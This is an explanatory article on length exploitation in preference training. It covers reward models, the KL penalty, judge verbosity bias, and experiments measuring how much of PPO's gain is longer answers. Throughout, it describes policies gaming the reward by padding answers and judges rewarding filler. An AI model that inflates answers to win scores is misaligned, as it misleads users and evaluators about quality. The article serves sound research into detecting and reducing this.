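# Length exploitation in preference optimization: how PPO, DPO and their variants learn to win with longer answers

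## What does it mean for a model to exploit length?

Length exploitation is a side effect of training language models on comparisons between answers. Developers show a rater two answers to the same question, record which one the rater prefers, and train the model to write answers that would win. Longer answers often win partly because they are longer, so the model learns to write long answers even when the question doesn't call for them.

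In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the average answer from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, grew from 1,171 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to 2,343 on a benchmark of chat questions after reinforcement learning to raise its answers' scores. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues cite reports of this pattern going back to 2020 and complain that earlier researchers mostly dismissed it as an artifact of the training algorithm.

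The classical form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons of answers and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they use the second model's predictions as a score and train the first model to raise it.

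### One comparison, from rater to model

Suppose a user asks whether 2100 will be a leap year, and the model produces two answers. One takes 60 words:

No. A year divisible by four is normally a leap year, but a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, 1900 was not, and 2100 will not be. The solar year is slightly shorter than 365.25 days, and dropping three leap days every 400 years corrects the drift.

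The other answer is 200 words long but contains no facts that aren't in the 60-word version. It praises the question, states the rule, repeats it as a bulleted list, and ends with a summary and an offer of further help.

A rater reads two answers to a question, perhaps in a hurry, and picks the longer one. The question and the two answers, labeled preferred and rejected, form a preference pair, which records the rater's choice but not the reason for it.

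To learn from such pairs, developers need a rule that connects choices to scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

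Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same question. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that this rule assumes consistent preferences, whereas real raters sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

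The model that produces the scores is the reward model. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer that gives a single number for a question and its answer. They then train it to make this quantity small for every pair:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model starts by giving both leap-year answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. Training raises the padded answer's score and lowers the short answer's, and the loss falls to 0.31 once the padded answer leads by one point. The formula doesn't specify which feature of the padded answer should raise its score, so the model could learn to reward the bullets, the friendly opening or the word count. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, however large the sample.

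The reward model then becomes the target for the policy, which is the language model in training. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, normally the one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of classical RLHF, has the policy write answers to a stock of questions, collects the reward model's scores, and makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this would push the policy towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a cost for straying from the reference model:

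$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is a question from the dataset, *y* an answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the policy and the reference model behave identically, and it grows when the policy often writes things the reference model would rarely write.

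The weight β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point; a small one leaves it free to chase the score. The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much this matters:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either leap-year answer, and the padded one scores half a point higher. At β = 1, the best policy writes the padded answer about 1.6 times as often as the short one. At β = 0.1, it writes the padded answer 148 times as often. Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04 in their main experiments on Llama-7B models. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, and the effect of β depends on the reward model's scale, since doubling every score is equivalent to halving β. Still, a small difference in reward can make the policy strongly favor padded answers.

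The KL penalty only weakly discourages a policy from padding its answers with greetings and closing summaries. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it helps by penalizing repetitive, degenerate text, which the reference model assigns a low probability. Greetings and summaries are ordinary sentences, so the penalty for them is probably much smaller.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The policy generates no answers during training, so there are none to score. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward implicitly, since the trained policy's probabilities imply a score for any answer, and β remains in the formula. Lamparth and colleagues observe that DPO also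 produces wordier models, so a separate reward model cannot fully explain the added length.

### Longer answers, length bias and length exploitation

Three different findings tend to go by the name "length problem", and each needs its own evidence.

Length growth is an increase in the length of a policy's answers during training. Counting words before and after training measures it, but doesn't measure quality. Lambert thinks the extra length was useful to raters in the case of Starling Beta, a chat model from March 2024 whose developers trained it with PPO. Its answers became longer, and it climbed ten places in Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. But the evidence consists of raters' votes, and raters may like length for its own sake.

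A scorer, whether a human rater or a reward model, has a length bias if it scores longer answers higher than their content warrants. Demonstrating this bias requires varying the length of an answer while keeping the content the same. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened or shortened and remain correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, producing wrong answers and concise correct ones, and then rewrote correct answers at greater length, to an average of 477 words. A sound reward model should score both the concise and the longer correct answers above the wrong ones. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, rewarded the longer versions. Some state-of-the-art reward models penalized them, so a reward model can also be biased against length.

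Length exploitation requires both a biased scorer and a policy that learns to write longer answers *because* length raises the score it trains on. A reward model can have a severe length bias and do no harm if nobody trains a policy against it, or if training constrains the policy enough. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese AI developer MiniMax, found that language models used to grade long chains of reasoning preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Testing and correcting the graders before training often failed to keep the bias out of the run, so MiniMax monitored for it during training and recalibrated the grader whenever the policy began writing longer outputs to raise its score.

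It isn't surprising that the checks beforehand fell short. Lamparth and colleagues describe the general problem that a test measures the scorer on a fixed set of answers, while training moves the policy towards different answers, on which the scorer may make very different errors.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also tests a variant of the Qwen3-8B run that takes length into account when it rescales the rewards. The standard run doubled the length of the answers. The variant's answers averaged 1,178 tokens, seven more than before training, and its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The paper reports gains comparable to the standard run's or better. For this one 8-billion-parameter model, then, most of the added length in the standard run looks like exploitation. The score comes from an automatic evaluation, so the gain may still partly reflect some bias other than a preference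 for length.

### Why length is a hard case

Extra words can be useful, so developers can't solve length exploitation simply by penalizing the policy for each one. Suppose a user asks how to fix a flat bicycle tyre at the roadside with a spare inner tube. A 60-word answer tells the rider to take off the wheel, lever off one side of the tyre, swap the tube, refit everything and pump. A 200-word answer adds that the rider should run a finger carefully round the inside of the tyre to find whatever caused the puncture, and put a little air in the new tube before fitting it so that the tyre doesn't pinch it. The longer answer is better because someone who follows the short one may leave a thorn in the tyre and puncture the new tube within minutes.

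So length is partly a legitimate signal. Singhal and colleagues allow that it may be a proper thing to optimize, because longer answers may be more informative. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if, once we know the question and the answer's other features, it has no further bearing on the answer's true quality. By that test, the 200 words about leap years are spurious. The 200 words about the tyre would be too if we had a complete list of the useful steps in each answer, because the steps make the answer better and the word count only rises with them. Nobody has such a list for every question, so length stands in for content that no one has measured. Lamparth and colleagues concede that their definition may class length as relevant for that reason.

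A reward model therefore has to judge, question by question, whether the extra words add any substance, which is harder than ignoring length. This is why *One Bias After Another* requires only that length not affect the score when correctness is the same. A reward model that was neutral about length everywhere would underrate the tyre answer.

### What a win rate can and cannot show

To test whether training has improved a model, developers usually take questions that were not in the training data, get an answer to each from the new model and from a baseline (often the reference model), and have a rater choose the better answer. The share of comparisons that the new model wins is its win rate. Because human raters are slow and expensive, the rater is often a second language model, called a judge. Singhal and colleagues used twelve simulated annotators, all running on OpenAI's models, and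 500 questions for each task. A model that wins 290 of 500 comparisons has a win rate of 58%, and a win rate of 50% is a draw.

Two policies could both reach a 58% win rate, one by learning to mention the thorn and the other by learning to greet the user and summarize its own answer. A judge with a length bias may reward both, so the win rate alone wouldn't distinguish them.

Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the resulting policy beat the reference model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with a real reward model. The length-only policy may still have written substantive answers, since the researchers suspect that the KL penalty steered it towards filling the space with more descriptive text. But because a reward with no information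 about quality produced almost the same win rate, the 58% alone is poor evidence that the reward model taught the policy anything besides writing longer answers.

The judge may also favour length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge of their own set-up. If the judge and the raters who supplied the training pairs both prefer long answers, the evaluation counts length exploitation as an improvement. Some benchmarks now report a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Even without that adjustment, any reported win rate should come with both models' average answer lengths. In the experiment above, the policy with the real reward model averaged 230 tokens per answer and the reference model averaged 100, so the policy's 58% win rate is much weaker evidence of better answers than 58% at equal length would be.

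## Where does the preference for longer answers come from?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using the choices of hired raters. The policies learned to write longer summaries than the ones people had posted on Reddit, because the raters preferred longer ones.

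To find out how much of the improvement was length, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the raters' choices. It predicts each choice from two things: which policies wrote the summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Written out, a model of this kind is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \gamma \log(\ell_A/\ell_B)\big)$$

where *q* is a policy's quality, ℓ is the length of its summary and γ measures how strongly raters respond to length. If both summaries are equally long, the last term is zero and only quality remains. With this adjustment, the policies' win rate against the human-written summaries fell by about five points, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over a model that had only learned from example summaries.

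That may understate raters' preference for length in other settings. The researchers kept only posts whose human summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens, and they asked for summaries shorter than 48 tokens, so the policies had little room to pad.

A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) collected preferences for much longer texts. OpenAI paid contractors to compare paragraph-length answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The paper doesn't test whether the contractors favored length, but the instructions they were given tend to favor longer answers. Raters were to look first for unsupported claims, then for an answer to the core question, then for additional helpful information, even if it didn't bear directly on the question. They were to consider irrelevant material last, except in extreme cases. A rater who followed these instructions would often choose the longer of two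 sound answers.

Most of these raters had an undergraduate degree. They spent about ten minutes on a comparison, so haste can't fully explain the preference for longer answers in this dataset.

### How large is the lean in the data?

Preferred answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones in the two widely used datasets that Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data, which consists of conversations with an assistant, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In OpenAI's Reddit summarization data, known as TL;DR, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Because answer lengths vary so much in HH, the gap there is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, compared with about a fifth in TL;DR.

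A reward model learns from which answer in each pair was preferred, and averages don't show how often that was the longer one. Singhal and colleagues therefore measured the accuracy of always picking the longer answer, which would be 50% if length were unrelated to preference. They did this on three datasets and also trained a reward model on each, starting from Llama-7B.

| Dataset | How each pair got its label | Accuracy of picking the longer answer | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
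|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Paid raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on the question site StackExchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | A model wrote one answer to be good and one to be bad | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

RLCD leans most strongly toward longer answers, even though no rater compared its answers. It generates each pair by changing the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be unhelpful to get the worse answer. Models apparently write less when told to be unhelpful. A dataset can therefore favor length even if nobody preferred longer answers.

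### From a small lean to a strong correlation

The last column of the table comes from a different measurement. Singhal and colleagues had a model write eight answers to each question, scored them with the reward model, and correlated the scores with length. A correlation of 1 means the score rises in a straight line with length, and 0 means there is no linear relation. On WebGPT the average correlation was 0.72, so length accounts for roughly half of the variation in score among answers to the same question. That is surprisingly high for a dataset in which the longer answer is preferred only 56% of the time.

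The pattern also appears outside those datasets. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the HH data and plotted its scores for 4,000 answers against their length. Scores rose clearly with length, although the preferred answers in HH are only about four tokens longer on average. The plot has no independent measure of quality, so some of the longer answers may have been better.

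A slight preference for longer answers in the training labels can partly explain why reward scores correlate with length. If a reward model's only input were which of two answers is longer, it would best match the WebGPT labels by giving the longer answer a 55.7% chance of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that is a lead of ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points. This lead is modest, but a correlation measures how closely scores follow length, whatever the size of the lead. If the reward model has learned little else, even a 0.23-point lead will dominate its scores.

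On WebGPT, the reward model had learned little besides a preference for length. Its accuracy of 61.5% is only about six points above that of always choosing the longer answer. On Stack and RLCD the margin is wider and the correlation between reward and length is lower, even though both datasets favor longer answers more strongly. The correlation therefore depends both on how strongly the data favors longer answers and on how much else the reward model can learn from the pairs.

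Length is also about the easiest thing to learn. Almost every training pair has a longer and a shorter answer, so almost every pair provides evidence about the value of length. A reward model usually produces its score at the last token of the answer, and that token's position gives the length. Learning that a puncture repair should include a search for the thorn is much harder. The model must recognize the advice and learn that it matters, and the training data must include enough pairs in which it decided which answer was preferred. Noisy labels make this harder still. In Nakano and colleagues' data, two raters agreed only 73% of the time.

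Singhal and colleagues checked this account by tracking individual pairs through five passes over the training data. They measured the model's confidence in each pair as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over all passes but the first. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model never learned to tell those answers apart. They then grouped the pairs by confidence and checked how often the longer answer had won in each group. It had usually won in the pairs the model got confidently right and lost in the pairs it got confidently wrong, where relying on length had misled the model. They suspect that a small set of easy pairs, most of which favor the longer answer, has a disproportionate effect on training.

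Reward models trained from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama were only slightly more accurate than those trained from the 7-billion-parameter version, though this comparison is weak evidence about much larger systems.

Shen and colleagues describe the same process in causal terms. They treat length as a confounder, a nuisance feature related to both the content of answers and the raters' choices, and the reward model uses it as a shortcut. The shortcut can go unnoticed because held-out pairs from the same dataset also favor longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives a similar explanation for reward models that favor features such as jargon and vagueness.

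If the preference for length comes from the data, data with the opposite bias should reverse it. Singhal and colleagues found this when they trained another reward model only on harmlessness judgements from Anthropic's data. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training a policy on it with PPO didn't lengthen the answers. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply, so raters who judge harmlessness will often pick the shorter one.

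The school mathematics test from *One Bias After Another* gives an idea of how large the error can be in either direction. DeBERTa picked a correct answer over a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. Four newer reward models of up to 8 billion parameters did so 75% to 85% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 56% to 71% of the time when it was verbose.

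### Do language-model judges share the preference?

Developers use judges to measure win rates and also to label preference pairs in place of human raters. A judge that favors longer answers can therefore bias the training data toward length too.

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), in which GPT-4 compared the answers of various open models with those of OpenAI's Davinci-003. Among models with 13 billion parameters, as Park and colleagues note, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. A dummy judge that always picked the answer with more unique tokens gave higher win rates than GPT-4 did, but the two sets of win rates had a nearly linear relationship (R² = 0.91).

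This is weaker evidence of length bias than it looks. A count of unique tokens ignores repetition, so stating the leap-year rule twice barely raises it. The count rises with variety, which often accompanies content. The correlation is also across different models, so a better model that writes more because it knows more would produce the same pattern.

The relation was much weaker across a different set of models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4-Turbo and introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). The correlation between a model's score and the average length of its answers was 0.364, and only 0.125 when calculated with the models' ranks instead of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the published table with an average of 567 tokens, slightly ahead of GPT-4o, which averaged 696. Different questions and models could account for the drop from 0.96, so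 these figures don't establish that judges improved.

A direct test of length preference compares two answers with the same content, one longer than the other. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes how to create the longer version by instructing a model to add on-topic but redundant sentences and no new information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used padded pairs to test five judges, scoring a preference for the longer version as positive and for the shorter as negative.

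| Judge | Verbosity bias on padded pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

So some judges reward filler heavily, and a developer's choice of judge could decide whether padding pays.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a larger study from two months later, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found little verbosity bias in any of them. The highest score was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges scored below 0.005. The paper suggests that the problem has shrunk a great deal over two generations of models. But it used one set of judging instructions and one fixed way of measuring the effect of a length difference, and it warns against generalizing to other tasks. The two studies also define their scores differently, so +0.44 and 0.010 can't be compared directly.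 Newer judges may well be less biased, but showing that would require testing old and new judges on the same padded pairs.

Length may matter most when two answers are otherwise similar in quality. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested speech-processing models on pairs of spoken answers that had been rated as ties and whose transcripts differed by at least five tokens. Every model favored the longer answer. The bias hardly changed the ranking of the systems being evaluated, partly because ties made up only about a fifth of the data. Preference training may be more affected by this bias, though, because developers often sample both answers in a pair from the same model, and such answers may be close in quality.

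### Do raters want length or information?

Longer answers also tend to contain more, and raters may prefer them for that content rather than for their length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that splits a judge's win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part due to "information mass", measured with conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the answer can't be predicted from the question). The analysis concludes that longer answers win mainly because they have more information mass. But information mass doesn't measure usefulness. An answer about leap years that digressed into the life of Julius Caesar would have high information mass even if the digression didn't help the reader.

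Evidence from summarization gives considerable support to the idea that human raters prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to score summaries separately for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points and overall quality. Their policies improved most on coverage, and coverage scores correlated closely with overall quality scores.

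They also investigated an odd result on news articles: raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the summary its publisher had written. The three sentences were about 50% longer and scored 6.23 out of 7, against 5.54. Adjusted to the shorter length, they would have scored 5.68, which removes about four fifths of the advantage. The raters had good reasons for their preference, though. When the researchers read the 20 comparisons that the three sentences won by the widest margins, they found that 13 of the publishers' summaries had left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that wasn't in it. A statistical adjustment for length removes the effect of some of these reasons along with the bias, because it treats a longer text that covers more the same as one that is only wordier.

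Instructions can also change what raters reward. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI told raters to treat each summary's length as its budget and to choose the summary that used its budget better. With this instruction, length had an insignificant effect on judged quality. Since a change of wording was enough to remove the earlier preference for length, that preference probably reflected, at least in part, a reasonable guess about what the researchers wanted.

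For automatic judges, *Judging the Judges* separates the two readings more cleanly because it pairs the padding test with one in which the shorter answer had been cut short, so the longer answer really was more complete. All five judges preferred the complete answer, with accuracies between 0.88 and 1.00. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore valued added information but gave no credit for filler, as the charitable reading predicts, while Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models rewarded both. None of these studies ran a comparable test with human raters and deliberately padded answers, so the evidence that human raters reward length itself is weaker than the evidence that some automatic judges do.

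A reward model can learn to favour length even if raters care only about content. Suppose every rater prefers the answer about the punctured tyre because it mentions the thorn, and would reject padding. The preferred answers will still be longer on average, and if few pairs in the data contain obvious padding, the reward model gets little evidence that length without content is worthless. It can fit the raters' choices by rewarding length, and it will then overrate padded answers when a policy starts producing them.

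## How much of PPO's improvement is added length?

When a reward model favors long answers, PPO can raise the policy's score by making its answers longer, better, or both. Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how much of the improvement came from length. They ran PPO on Llama-7B policies for the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD tasks, with a reward model trained on each dataset, and compared 500 answers from each policy with 500 from its reference model. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

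These experiments date from 2023 and used a model that was small even then, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest. The methods are still useful because they separate the gain from added length from other gains, which a single win rate combines.

### Comparing answers of equal length

PPO might have improved answers of every length while also making them longer, so a rise in both length and score doesn't prove that length caused the higher scores. The researchers therefore sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average score rose within each bin.

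Suppose answers fall into two length bins, short and long. Before training, short answers score 0, long answers score 1, and 80% of answers are short, so the average score is 0.2. Training raises the score in each bin by 0.1 and cuts the share of short answers to 20%. The new average is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Of that gain, 0.1 (about 14%) comes from better scores at the same length, and 0.6 comes from writing long answers more often.

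With many bins, the part of the gain that remains at equal length is a weighted average:

$$\text{WRG} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in bin *b*, and $w_b$ is that bin's share of all answers from before and after training combined. WRG stands for weighted reward gain. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share of the gain that length doesn't explain.

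| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of PPO's gain came from longer answers. This fits with the reward model having learned little besides length from that dataset. On both WebGPT and RLCD, a 40-token increase in length often added more reward than PPO did at a fixed length.

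The researchers repeated the runs with a stronger KL penalty, raising β from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT, the total gain under the stronger penalty was 0.20, of which 0.03 remained at equal length. The weaker penalty gave four times the total gain, but all of the increase came from longer answers. The weaker penalty did increase the gain at equal length on Stack, from 0.37 to 0.48, and on RLCD, from 0.12 to 0.25.

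I would treat these percentages as rough.

Average scores elsewhere in the same paper imply a gain of 0.70 for the standard WebGPT run, compared with 0.82 here. The reference model also probably wrote few answers as long as PPO's, so the length bins with the most weight after training may contain few earlier answers for comparison.

The share of the improvement that goes with length can also include better answers as well as padding. Two examples in the paper show the difference. One question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. The reference model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then discussed the other options for a paragraph. Another question asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The reference model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO policy began with muscle control, moved on to safety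 concerns and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Both PPO answers fall into longer bins, so any reward they gained by moving to those bins counts as length, although only the magnet answer got better.

### A reward for length alone

The binned analysis concerns reward, and a policy can gain reward without winning more comparisons. To find out how much of the win rate length could produce, the researchers removed the reward model and trained policies on this formula:

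$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{N} - 1\right|$$

*N* is a target length: 156 tokens on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of exactly 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, and answers of 100 and 212 tokens both get 0.64, regardless of content. Training kept the KL penalty, except in one variant that set it to zero.

They also tried getting long answers more simply, by sampling eight from the reference model and keeping the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the reference model, with the average answer length in brackets.

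| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward model on all three tasks. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about four points, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

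In direct comparisons, the length-only policy beat the standard PPO policy 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD, which is close to a draw, but only 43% of the time on Stack. Both Stack policies wrote about 250 tokens, so the standard policy must have learned something from the reward model that it couldn't have learned from a length target. This fits the 53% share in the binned analysis. The win rates against the reference model, 59% and 58%, didn't show this difference between the policies.

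On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest samples averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the policy averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. If length were all that mattered to the judges, the longer answers should have won more often, so the length-only policy seems to have learned something besides writing longer answers.

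It isn't obvious how it could have. The formula gives two answers of equal length the same reward, so the exact solution of the PPO objective keeps their relative odds from the reference model. A policy that reached this solution would write the reference model's usual answers in a different mix of lengths. One possible explanation is that the longest of eight random samples often rambles, which would make it a weak baseline. Another is that a real training run, which stops short of the exact solution, teaches the policy a general habit of developing its answers.

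On RLCD, the variant without a KL penalty wrote 163 tokens and won 51%, while the policy with the penalty wrote 98 tokens and won 64%. One possible reason is that the penalty pushes the policy to fill the extra space with sensible text. The Stack result is harder to interpret because the formula doesn't explain why the policy's answers grew to 252 tokens when the reference model already averaged 203, almost exactly the target of 200.

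### Holding length down during PPO

Singhal and colleagues then kept the original reward models and tried four changes to PPO, including the stronger KL penalty and a length penalty, σ(1 − len(*y*)/*N*). Here σ is a running standard deviation of the rewards and *N* is roughly the reference model's average length. With *N* at 100, a 230-token answer is penalized by 1.3 standard deviations.

They tried replacing answers more than 24 tokens longer than that average with other answers from the same batch. They also tried reward scaling, which subtracts a running mean from each reward and divides by the running standard deviation. Scaling changes the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, so it may partly work like a change in β, even though it doesn't target length.

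The table shows the average length of each policy's answers and its win rate against standard PPO.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
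| Long answers dropped | 127 tokens, 48% | did not converge | did not converge |
| Length penalty | did not converge | did not converge | 72 tokens, 44% |

Four of the twelve runs failed to converge (the reward didn't rise during training). The other eight ended with longer answers than the reference model and a lower reward than standard PPO. On RLCD, the stronger KL penalty didn't shorten the answers. The researchers conclude that length is hard to separate from reward once the reward model has learned to favor it. Changing the preference data before training the reward model looked more promising to them.

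The WebGPT results are more hopeful because the reward-scaled policy tied with the standard policy while writing 128 tokens instead of 230. The reward model still scored the standard policy's answers 0.30 points higher on average. The extra hundred tokens raised the reward without detectably changing the win rate, which is consistent with length exploitation. On RLCD, all three policies with shorter or similar-length answers lost to standard PPO, so the methods that stopped length growth there also reduced quality, though possibly for reasons unrelated to length.

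### Weak points in the 2023 experiments

The win rates all come from a panel of simulated annotators running on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The panel's designers found that it agrees well with human raters. If it still favors longer answers, that bias partly explains why the standard and length-only policies have similar win rates.

Some of the results count against this explanation. The panel didn't favor the longest samples on WebGPT, and it gave the 163-token RLCD policy no clear advantage over a reference model that averaged 59 tokens. On Stack, however, the longest of eight samples won a statistically significant 57% of the time. The researchers had selected those samples only for length, but the panel may have preferred them because they were more informative, and the experiment can't distinguish that from a preference for length itself.

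The training method may also have exaggerated the role of length. To fit the models on two graphics processors, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Learning to write longer answers may be easier under that restriction than learning to write better ones. Every PPO policy in the study used LoRA, so the experiments can't show whether this happened.

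The 256-token limit on answers sampled for evaluation also affected the results. The Stack policy's answers averaged 257 tokens, so practically all of them reached the limit. The policy couldn't earn much more reward by writing longer, so the 53% share unrelated to length is probably higher than it would have been with a higher limit. The researchers acknowledge this and add that technical questions may also require the policy to learn more than length. They find it encouraging that reward on Stack rose even for answers already at the limit.

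On WebGPT, PPO training cut answers off at 156 tokens, but the trained policy's answers averaged 230, longer than any it had been rewarded for. If many training answers hit the limit, the reward model scored unfinished text, and the policy had little chance to learn where to stop. The limit may therefore explain some of the increase from 100 to 230 tokens.

### Do newer reward models show the same effect?

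*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites the 2023 study as the cleanest precedent for quality gains that turn out to be length gains, and claims in a heading that length explains most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF. That claim is too broad to rest on three datasets and one 7-billion-parameter model, especially since about half the reward gain on Stack remained when comparing outputs of equal length.

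The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and it is less direct than a replication that repeated the binned analysis and the length-only reward with a current reward model would be.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO without a KL penalty drove answers close to the maximum length the policy could generate, and adding the penalty shortened them. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With Qwen3-4B, answers to one set of chat questions grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens as the score on that set rose from 66.6 to 85.8. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, but the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. A version of the run that accounted for length avoided most of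 the growth and kept the gains.

Newer reward models seem to depend less on length, though the measurements differ too much for exact comparison. The within-question correlation on WebGPT in 2023 was 0.72. *One Bias After Another* reports rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 for two recent 8-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench 2. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The longest candidate won on 30.8% of those prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance.

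Newer data doesn't guarantee the improvement, however. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a reward model trained in the standard way on a more recent preference dataset from Skywork, a developer of open reward models. The model's scores still correlated with length (0.53), even though the data contained no explicit preference for longer answers.

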